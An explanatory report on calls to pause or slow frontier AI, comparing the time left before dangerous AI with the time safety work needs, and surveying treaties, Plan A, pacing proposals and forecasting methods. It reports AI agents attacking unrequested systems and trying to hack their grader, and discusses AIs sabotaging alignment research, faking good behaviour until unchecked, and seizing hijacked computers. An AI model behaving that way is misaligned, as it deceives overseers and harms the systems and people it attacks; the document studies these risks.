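# Calls to pause AI and the time left to make it safe

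## What a pause, a runway and human-level AI mean

Calls to pause artificial intelligence (AI) are proposals that companies and governments temporarily stop making the most capable AI systems more capable. In an early and well-known example from 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking for a six-month halt. More than 1,100 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*. In 2026, people inside the industry made milder proposals. Employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier* in July. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more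 slowly.

Most of these proposals depend on comparing two lengths of time. The runway, or time left, is the time until AI systems exist that would cause a catastrophe if they were misaligned, meaning that they pursued goals their developers did not intend. The time needed is how long safety research would take, at a stated level of effort, to make those systems acceptably safe. Safety work succeeds in time only if the time needed is no longer than the time left. Both are uncertain, so the comparison can give only a probability.

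As an invented example, suppose the runway is equally likely to be one, three or ten years, and safety work is equally likely to need two or five years, regardless of the runway. Safety work then finishes in time in three of the six equally likely combinations. A two-year pause during which safety work continues lengthens the runways to three, five and twelve years, and the work finishes in time in five of the six. The pause makes no difference where the runway was ten years, since the work would have finished anyway. It also makes no difference where the runway was one year and the work needs five, since three years is still too short. It helps only where safety work would have been late by two years or less. If the pause also stops safety work, the chance of finishing in time stays at one half, because the time needed grows by as much as the runway.

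Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, and it is separate from how capable the system is. Amodei describes a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program that was grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage. This is why the runway depends on capability.

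### How companies build a frontier model, and what a pause would stop

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. To build one, a company runs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts a huge body of text and other data well (pretraining). The company then trains the model further on particular tasks and kinds of behaviour (post-training). Meanwhile, researchers keep running smaller experiments to find better methods. Once the model is finished, the company uses chips to run it for customers (inference).

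A pause could apply to any of these activities. The 2023 letter covered only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Since then, more of the gains have come from post-training, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's summary of that year's international expert review. A rule aimed only at large pretraining runs would therefore leave much of the work unrestricted.

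One small example came in November 2026, when Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. StanislavKrym (2026) described pretraining as "paused" in a LessWrong post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, but Anthropic's other research went on. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate that the delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model somewhat underestimates the effect.

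Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and has sketched a much stricter version in *How to pace the US frontier*. A government would order companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers, which leaves none for training. Companies could still make some progress by stockpiling training data for later and finding cheaper ways to run existing models. A strict version of the rule would also hold back safety research that needs a lot of computing power, because it would get none. An exemption would help, but the group expects regulators to have trouble telling safety research from capabilities research, because most projects mix the two. Losing safety research would matter in the invented example above, where the whole benefit of the pause came from safety work continuing through it.

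### Pausing, pacing, banning and delaying a release

A pause stops work that makes the most capable AI systems more capable, for either a fixed or an open-ended period. Pacing slows the growth of those capabilities without stopping it. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz repeats an analogy from Daniel Eth, who writes on AI safety. Eth compares pausing to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine to the back of a car that is already going 65 miles an hour.

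Writers differ on whether "pacing" includes a pause. The AI Futures Project counts as pacing any measure that moderates when AIs above a given capability level appear, and lists a temporary pause as the simplest such measure. Amodei distinguishes the two. In his September essay, he wrote that pacing requires only that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and that outsiders confirm this, not that training halt. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and in the same passage argued for slowing down.

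The signatories of the July statement ask for less than either. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that more than 1,200 employees signed it and that the text does not call for a stop or a pause. According to Fortune (2026), they want the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, which they think the world lacks. The statement does not specify when anyone should use these tools to slow down.

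A pause, unlike a permanent ban, is meant to end. An open-ended pause can look much like a ban, and the difference is whether its supporters have named a condition for lifting it. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown, with the aim of preventing existentially dangerous AIs until people know with high confidence how to build them safely. That could last many years, but it would end once people had that knowledge. He would also have development resume if negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, but as slowly as possible without losing to China.

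Delaying the release of a finished model is different from pausing development. Fortune reported that in 2026, once officials had examined what GPT-5.6 could do, OpenAI had to postpone its general release and offer it in tiers with restricted access. Such a delay can keep a dangerous tool away from criminals, but it does not necessarily lengthen the runway, because the model already exists and its developer may still be able to use it internally, for instance to write the code for its successor.

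### Why forecasters replaced "human-level AI"

Human-level AI, meaning AI that does virtually all cognitive work as well as people, is the obvious end point for the runway, but a poor one because abilities arrive unevenly. The international review published in February 2026 called the performance of AI systems "jagged", Vietnam Investment Review reported. The best had reached gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet systems still failed at some seemingly simple tasks. heise online gives counting objects as an example. The particular weaknesses change from one generation of models to the next, but a system can be superhuman at writing code while its judgment about which research to pursue is still weak. By the time its weakest skill reaches human level, its strongest may be far beyond that level and may have been dangerous for some time.

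People also disagree about whether human-level AI already exists. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), a near-synonym, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Around the start of 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball argued that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, met that definition. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed and concluded that the field should define clearer milestones. Forecasts also depend on the definition used. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

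Cotra's own remedy, in a later issue of Planned Obsolescence, is to ask what would happen to a line of work if the people vanished. Farm machinery greatly multiplies a farmer's output, but without people the harvest would be zero. Machines reach what she calls adequacy when they can just barely keep production going on their own. At parity, losing the machines would slow the work more than losing the people. At supremacy, removing the people would speed it up, as in chess, where a human partner now makes a computer play worse. Years may separate these points, and Cotra warns that for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

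The AI Futures Project uses three milestones of a similar kind, and they have become common currency in the debate about pausing.

- **Automated Coder.** The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. This is the wording of Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. It is Cotra's parity test applied to programming, so human engineers might still be useful when it arrives.
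- **Superhuman AI Researcher.** A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. What this adds to coding is "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI.** In almost every kind of cognitive work, the AI matches or beats the leading human experts, and so could automate nearly all white-collar jobs. This comes closest to the ordinary idea of human-level AI, although it sets the bar at top experts.

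The length of the runway depends a lot on which of these milestones ends it. At the turn of 2026, Lifland's median dates were the middle of 2032 for the Automated Coder and January 2035 for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Counting from January 2026, that made the runway six and a half years to the first milestone and nine to the second. Both dates are now out of date, but newer forecasts still show a gap between milestones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, but give Top-Expert-Dominating AI only a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

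### Takeoff, and where the danger begins

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating its own development to far exceeding human ability. In the AI Futures Project's account, automated coding first speeds up experiments, automated research taste then improves the choice of experiments, and AI systems finally improve their successors without human help. The group's simulations range from a takeoff that lasts months from the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher to one that stalls until more chips arrive. Tom Davidson, in a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, instead measured takeoff from the point where AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to the point where it could automate all of them, so much of the takeoff may come before the Automated Coder.

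Whether takeoff counts as part of the runway depends on when one thinks the danger begins. Lifland and colleagues worry most about the period after the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives, when a misaligned one could shape the systems that follow it. Amodei worries about an earlier danger, which does not depend on reaching any of the three milestones. He wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists six things people may be counting down to, including a given capability, a visible takeover by AI, and the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The point of no return arguably matters most for safety work, but it is very hard to date because control might be lost gradually, with no obvious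 sign.

### Calendar time and research time

Twelve months on the calendar can contain very different amounts of research. A year with ten times as many researchers, or with better models to study, is not the same year. Let *W* be the safety work still to do, counted in years at today's speed, and let *r*(*t*) be the speed of safety research at a future time *t*, with today's speed set at 1. The time needed, *N*, is then the point at which the accumulated work reaches *W*:

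∫₀ᴺ *r*(*t*) d*t* = *W*

If *W* is six years and the speed never changes, *N* is six years. If the speed triples after two years, the remaining four years of work take sixteen months, and *N* falls to three years and four months. Hiring alone is unlikely to raise *r* in proportion to the number of researchers, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

Having better models to study can raise it too. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect. He wrote that studying their alignment then would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He considers today's models far more informative, and believes that spending one or two extra years on alignment with them could greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project values time late in the takeoff most,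 since smarter AIs could by then do part of the alignment research themselves. That benefit depends on being able to trust them, and the group worries that capable AIs could sabotage the research or align the next model to themselves.

AI also speeds up the capabilities research that shortens the runway. If it accelerated safety and capabilities research equally, the time needed to make AI safe and the time left to do it would shrink together, and the comparison between them would stay the same. Some proposals aim to change that result by shifting the balance between the two kinds of research. One of the AI Futures Project's options would reserve at least 70% of a company's computing power for customers and 25% for safety research that it must publish, leaving 5% for making its models more capable.

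## What calls for a pause assume

Comparing the time left with the time needed does not by itself lead to a pause. Someone could think the time left is far too short and still prefer to hire more safety researchers, or expect a pause to do nothing except hand the lead to a less careful company. To get from the comparison to "stop now", a person needs something like five premises:

1. Dangerous AI may arrive soon.
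2. Nobody can date its arrival well enough to wait until shortly before it.
3. Safety work will take longer than the time left.
4. People would use extra time to make AI safer.
5. A pause would in fact add time.

People who call for a pause or a slowdown rarely spell out all five, and they disagree about several of them.

### What follows from only some of the premises

If dangerous AI may arrive soon, safety research is urgent, but it does not follow that anyone should slow down. If the research needed six months and dangerous AI were two years away, companies could continue at full speed. If the research will take longer than the time left, there is reason to act, but more money for safety research might work as well as a pause.

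The case for a pause also assumes that a pause would add time and that people would use it. Even if both assumptions hold, the pause need not start now. If everyone knew that dangerous AI would arrive in January 2035 and that safety work would finish two years too late, governments could let development run until late 2034 and then stop it for two years. By then people would have had eight more years of benefits, and researchers would have much better models to study. This plan fails only because nobody knows the date. Unpredictability therefore affects when to pause much more than whether to pause.

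Someone who thinks the danger may be near, and that its timing may be impossible to predict, has good reason to prepare for a pause even if they are unsure about everything else. Society gives up much less by building the means to stop quickly than by stopping.

If safety researchers made no progress during a pause, it would delay the danger without reducing it, although people would presumably value the extra years. A pause would add little usable time if rivals kept going or if faster progress afterwards made up the lost ground. Someone who accepts all five premises can conclude only that pausing soon would lower the risk, and would still need to weigh that benefit against the drawbacks of a pause.

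### Six months, or no set end

The best-known call for a pause, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), now has 31,810 signatures. It sets a standard of proof but gives no date for when AI will become dangerous. Under this standard, companies should develop powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and they must be more confident when a system's potential effects are greater. The signatories thought companies were far from meeting this standard, since not even a model's creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control" it.

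The unpredictability here concerns what a new model will be able to do, not the date of a milestone. The two are related, because if nobody can foresee the next model's abilities, nobody can say which model will be the first dangerous one. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it may be important for the most advanced projects to limit the growth of the computing power they use. The signatories also quoted this statement and replied, "That point is now."

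During the six months, companies and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders, that would make AI systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, developers and policymakers were to speed up work on new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability rules and public funding for safety research. The institute did not argue that six months would be enough for any of this, and six months seems very optimistic for new regulators. However, it asked for a pause of "at least" six months, and for a government moratorium if companies did not stop quickly.

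In September 2025, the same institute replaced the fixed period with conditions. Its Statement on Superintelligence, which has more than 134,000 signatories, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), refused to sign the 2023 letter. In a reply for TIME, he called a six-month pause better than nothing but far too little. He was worried about AI that is smarter than people. He thought no one could calculate in advance when systems would cross the important thresholds, and that a company might cross one without noticing. He also thought people could not learn from the mistake and try again, because he expected the first failure to kill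 everyone.

Yudkowsky asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted a ceiling on the computing power used in training, lowered over the years as training methods became more efficient, and he wanted countries to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He gave no date, but his argument hardly depends on one. He thought safety could easily take decades, and if so, even fifteen years would be too short. He said less about how people would use the time. He named precision, preparation and new scientific insights as requirements, but said that nobody had a plan for meeting them.

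### A treaty that could last decades

In November 2025, researchers at MIRI turned a demand much like Yudkowsky's into a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The coalition would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, and anyone with more than 16 top-end AI chips of the time (together worth roughly $500,000) would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

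Scher and colleagues argue against waiting to pause later, because the field has no reliable way to predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities. They say governments should instead set conservative limits and accept that they may stop too early. Past progress has also been uneven. On average, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, something that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and regulators could anticipate the change. But one invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the requirement by a factor of about seven, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another jump like that could come with little warning.

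They would have reason to stop early even if forecasts were good, because a pause gets harder to enforce as time passes. Chips spread to more places, and governments may build secret facilities. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to control who runs AI systems as well as who trains them, which is much more intrusive.

Uncertainty is also why the halt might last decades. Nobody knows how hard alignment is, so the treaty has to allow for it being very hard, though leaders could lift the restrictions sooner if it proved easier. The group thinks a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Even if alignment were solved quickly, the group expects governments to want years to deal with misuse, unemployment and the concentration of power.

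They think superintelligence could come soon, and they cite independent experts whose median dates for AI that automates AI research range from 2028 to 2033. But their main argument is that many experts see around a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction, and that nobody would accept such odds in any other field. They acknowledge that a halt would give up beneficial AI and the American lead. One gap in their argument is that they don't say what period the 10% covers. A 10% risk spread over a century is a much weaker reason to stop this year than a 10% risk in the next three years. Their argument about enforcement fills only part of that gap.

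### Plan A, which does need short timelines

The AI Futures Project starts with assumptions about when advanced AI will arrive. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends but does not predict a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the six authors, has a median forecast of the end of 2028 for the full automation of AI research, according to an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). His co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim is for development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

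Kokotajlo sums the plan up in four principles.

- Governments buy time by preventing a runaway acceleration of AI research.
- Companies publish nearly everything about how they train their models.
- Many companies and countries get access to advanced AI.
- The countries make the progress reversible. If the deal collapses, they destroy the data centres built since it began, because a renewed race with ten or a hundred times more computing power would go even faster.

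The reversibility principle is meant to protect the time the pause adds. Without it, a failed deal could leave the world with less time than before.

Under the deal, development would continue until the mid-2030s, then pause at roughly the level of Top-Expert-Dominating AI. People would then use those AIs, under tight security, for alignment research, and could extend the pause for as long as the problem remained unsolved. Kokotajlo expects the work to be slow, partly because a capable, misaligned AI might understand its situation and behave well until it no longer had to. A clean test result would therefore not prove that the work was done. The authors give something like this plan a 5 to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

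Plan A makes sense only if superintelligence is close. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the group's earlier scenario *AI 2027*, explains why a slowdown should not be too slow. Arms control agreements break down, and by his count the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The group estimates that a country could hide about 1.5% of its own AI chips, which might be enough for a covert project to reach dangerous AI in a little over a decade. Training also takes less computing power over time, until a few scattered supercomputers are enough. He concludes that people should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two.

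So if superintelligence were forty years away, a deal signed today would probably collapse before it did any good. Alexander accepts something close to this. He writes that he is wrong about everything if the world is heading only for "a few cool gee-whiz AI innovations in the 2040s". Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence is probably coming soon, but he writes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that anyone who disagrees should "absolutely not" want the plan.

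The MIRI researchers worry about the same things, including failed treaties and cheaper training. They would restrict research more tightly and prepare for a longer halt. Plan A instead relies on getting useful alignment work out of very capable AIs before the deal breaks down. The MIRI researchers call a similar idea, a short pause in which AI does the alignment research, "an irresponsible gamble".

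### Slowing down without a pause

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement by AI company employees, rests on only two of the five premises: the danger may be near, and nobody can say when it will arrive. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this will speed up progress. They conclude that society "may need the option to buy time" and should get ready. The full text appears in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

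This let people with different views sign. Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, wrote that he does not know whether or when a slowdown will be necessary, but that failing to plan for one would be negligent. His colleague Micah Carroll thinks the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

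Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement much too soft. He said experts disagree about whether AI has a 2 to 20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. The analogy is fair about the size of the risk, but one authority can close a bridge, whereas the signatories complain that no company or country dares to slow down alone. A more serious weakness is that the statement doesn't specify what event should trigger a slowdown. If Yudkowsky is right that a company could cross a critical line unnoticed, governments might develop the means to slow AI down but fail to use them in time.

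Amodei signed the statement, and in September 2026 he went further, giving two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He thought that, if unchecked, AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. His worry depends on both reasons, because the incident was evidence that current systems can be badly misaligned, and faster progress would leave less time to fix this before such systems became much more dangerous.

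Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In November he added an outline for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

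Amodei rejects a pause for three reasons. He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, which amounts to doubting that a pause would gain usable time. He expects AI to bring great benefits, which a pause would delay. He also believes companies can build AI safely, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this kind of optimism more than he argues for it.

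In June, Anthropic had seemed to take a different position. It was the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The two positions are compatible if the mechanism is a precaution that Anthropic hopes nobody will need.

Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time is needed, and this difference explains much of the dispute between pacing and pausing. Amodei hopes for a year or two, but Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. That is far longer than the American lead over China, so in Lifland's view slowing down only in the United States could not be enough.

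| Proposal | Request | Does it need dangerous AI to be near? | When would the slowdown end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2023 | No training beyond GPT-4 | No date given | After six months or more |
| Yudkowsky in TIME, 2023 | No large training runs anywhere | No | No end set |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | A treaty to halt progress | No, though they think it may be | When alignment research has a long record of success |
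| AI Futures Project, 2026 | A slowdown, then a pause at expert level | Yes | Around 2040, or later if alignment is unsolved |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Tools for slowing down | A real chance of it | No slowdown requested yet |
| Amodei, 2026 | Slower progress, no pause | Yes | No fixed end |

### The argument without a date

The proposals that do not depend on short timelines share an argument, stated here more sharply than in any of them. Nobody can tell in advance which round of development will produce the first dangerous system. It could be the next one, and the developer might not notice until afterwards. A catastrophe would be permanent, while people could end an unnecessary pause. Developers should therefore stop until they can show that the next step is safe.

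A simple condition makes the trade-off visible. Let *q* be the chance that the next year of development leads to catastrophe, *s* the share of that risk that a year's pause would remove for good, *L* the loss in a catastrophe and *C* the cost of the pause. The pause is worth it if

*q* × *s* × *L* > *C*

The calculation doesn't use an arrival date. If *q* were 1% and *s* were a tenth (both invented figures), it would be worth accepting harm of up to a thousandth of the loss. If the loss were the death of all eight billion people, that would be equivalent to eight million deaths.

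This still requires *q* to be more than negligible, and not knowing when dangerous AI will arrive does not guarantee that. Someone who is unsure whether it will arrive in 2060 or 2160 does not know the date either, but has little reason to pause this year. The argument therefore still needs a weaker version of the premise that dangerous AI may arrive soon. It needs some evidence of a real near-term chance, but does not need to predict a particular year.

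Without such evidence, the argument would have applied at any time in the past. It could have been used to call for stopping at GPT-2 in 2019, and people did use it to call for stopping at GPT-4 in 2023. Companies trained stronger systems anyway, and no catastrophe has followed. Each year without one is a modest reason to lower one's estimate of *q*, though it doesn't refute the argument, since a catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening usually doesn't happen. The Hugging Face incident and the recent acceleration are reasons to raise the estimate.

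The stakes are also open to dispute. Timothy B. Lee, a critic of Plan A quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, does not think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence. If he is right, *L* may be much smaller than the people calling for a pause assume, whatever the date. Some of the harm from a pause would also be irreversible. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and a long pause could delay other cures and lead to many similar deaths.

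The share *s* depends on people using the time well and on the pause adding time at all. Whether it adds time depends on whether countries can verify each other's compliance and whether China would stop too. The argument also needs a condition for resuming that developers could meet, because ignorance of the date could last forever. Scher and colleagues suggest a years-long record of solving alignment problems and an established consensus that the methods work. If failures can stay hidden, as Kokotajlo fears, even that record might not be enough to tell whether it was safe to resume.

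## How the time left is estimated

People who argue for a pause need evidence that dangerous AI could arrive soon, even if they don't give a date. Forecasters look for it in measured trends, models of what drives AI progress, the judgment of experts and crowds, and AI companies' statements about their own work.

### Extending a trend

Forecasters most often extend a trend from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures an AI system's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, though AI agents usually finish several times faster.

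METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that links the chance of success to the length of the task. If a task takes a person time *t*, a simple version of the curve puts the agent's chance of completing it at

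*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵝ)

The chance is one half when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a system with a 50% chance on a 40-hour task would have an 80% chance on a 10-hour task. These chances are averages over very different tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but it succeeded every time on a third of the tasks of roughly that length and failed every time on another third.

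The horizon has grown exponentially since 2019, and its growth has sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. By early 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but as Cotra (2026) pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings.

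*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder set of tasks that METR released in November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Few people will spend months on a test task, so most of the human times in the new set are estimates, which makes the current horizon quite uncertain.

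To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster has to choose a target:

months to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

A working week is about 40 hours and a working year about 2,000. Going from one to the other takes log₂(50), or about 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months each, that is 20 months, which from November 2026 means the summer of 2028. If the target is three years of work, the answer is log₂(150), or about 7.2 doublings, and 26 months. Tripling the target adds only 1.6 doublings, or just under six months. (A year of work here means one connected project. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task.)

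The assumed growth rate matters much more than the target:

| Doubling time | One year of work | Three years of work |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months throughout | 20 months | 26 months |
| 7 months throughout, close to the long-run rate | 40 months | 51 months |
| 3.6 months at first, each doubling 10% quicker than the last | 16 months | 19 months |
| 3.6 months at first, each doubling 50% slower than the last | 65 months | 130 months |

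The two changing rates are invented, but they reflect a real disagreement. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite after 36 months, meaning that a system could handle a task of any length, as a well-run company perhaps can. METR found in March 2025 that a plain exponential fitted its data better than a curve that rises to infinity in this way, and it has seen no sign of a slowdown.

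A horizon also describes only the kind of task that METR can test. Most of its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers a computer can check. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's full day of work, because the professional knows the project and METR's tasks are "cleaner" than real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* makes the same criticism more sharply. In METR's original study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which were the most like real engineering.

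The November update tested this weakness. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. A year earlier, models were "clearly below the bar" on designing evaluations, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 has reached "borderline above the bar". There are only a few such tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on hard-to-verify work.

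### What happens on real work

Horizons are much shorter in data from inside the AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Naam (2026) compared horizons based on METR's data with those for the work that staff at OpenAI and Google give their AI agents. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's real-work horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives Naam's real-work figures as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

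A 33-fold gap is only five doublings, so if the real-work horizon grew at METR's pace, it would reach any given length 18 months later than the test horizon. Naam's stronger argument is that the real-work horizon is growing much more slowly than that.

OpenAI's figures give some support to both sides. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI's agents, working without human help, completed 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and that in October they completed 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's type of curve to each month's two figures, using the middle of each range, gives a rough 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling about every five months. But the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes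 to 16, so the agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

Which measure matters depends on how people use the agents. An engineer who checks all of an agent's work can gain a lot from it even if it fails half the time. A company that would rather lose its engineers than its AI needs far more dependable agents, so Naam's measure is arguably closer to what the Automated Coder requires. But some real tasks need permission or a decision that only a colleague can give. If a fifth of tasks were like that, no agent, however capable, could complete more than 80% of them alone.

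### Modelling the causes

The AI Futures Project built its AI Futures Model to address questions that extending a trend line can't answer. These include why the line rises, and what would happen if chips became scarce or if AI took over the research that makes AI better.

The model's central quantity is effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. A company that triples both increases its effective compute ninefold. The forecaster estimates how quickly computing power and efficiency will grow and how much effective compute the Automated Coder will require. The model then simulates progress until effective compute reaches that level.

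In the model, AI takes over coding and then the choice of experiments, which raises effective compute sooner than people alone would. Because nobody knows the right values for the model's assumptions, the forecasters run it many times with different ones and get a range of dates.

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better AI. He is least sure that extra labour will keep producing more research, because experiments also need chips. If a laboratory added researchers but had no spare chips, they would mostly be waiting for results. Davidson thinks recent progress rules out the strongest form of this objection, though a chip shortage could still slow progress later.

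The required level of effective compute is the hardest number to choose. The model originally relied on METR's horizons to set it, but in August 2026 Lifland and colleagues wrote that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift. They prefer coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers.

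Their simplified version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the method tracks the uplift minus 1 and assumes that this grows exponentially:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. These estimates give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the date at May 2028.

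The evidence for the present uplift is poor. A METR study found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times faster, but METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average speedup of 4 times in an April survey. The formula's estimate for the arrival of the Automated Coder moves to spring 2030 with an uplift of 1.04 and to autumn 2027 with an uplift of 4.

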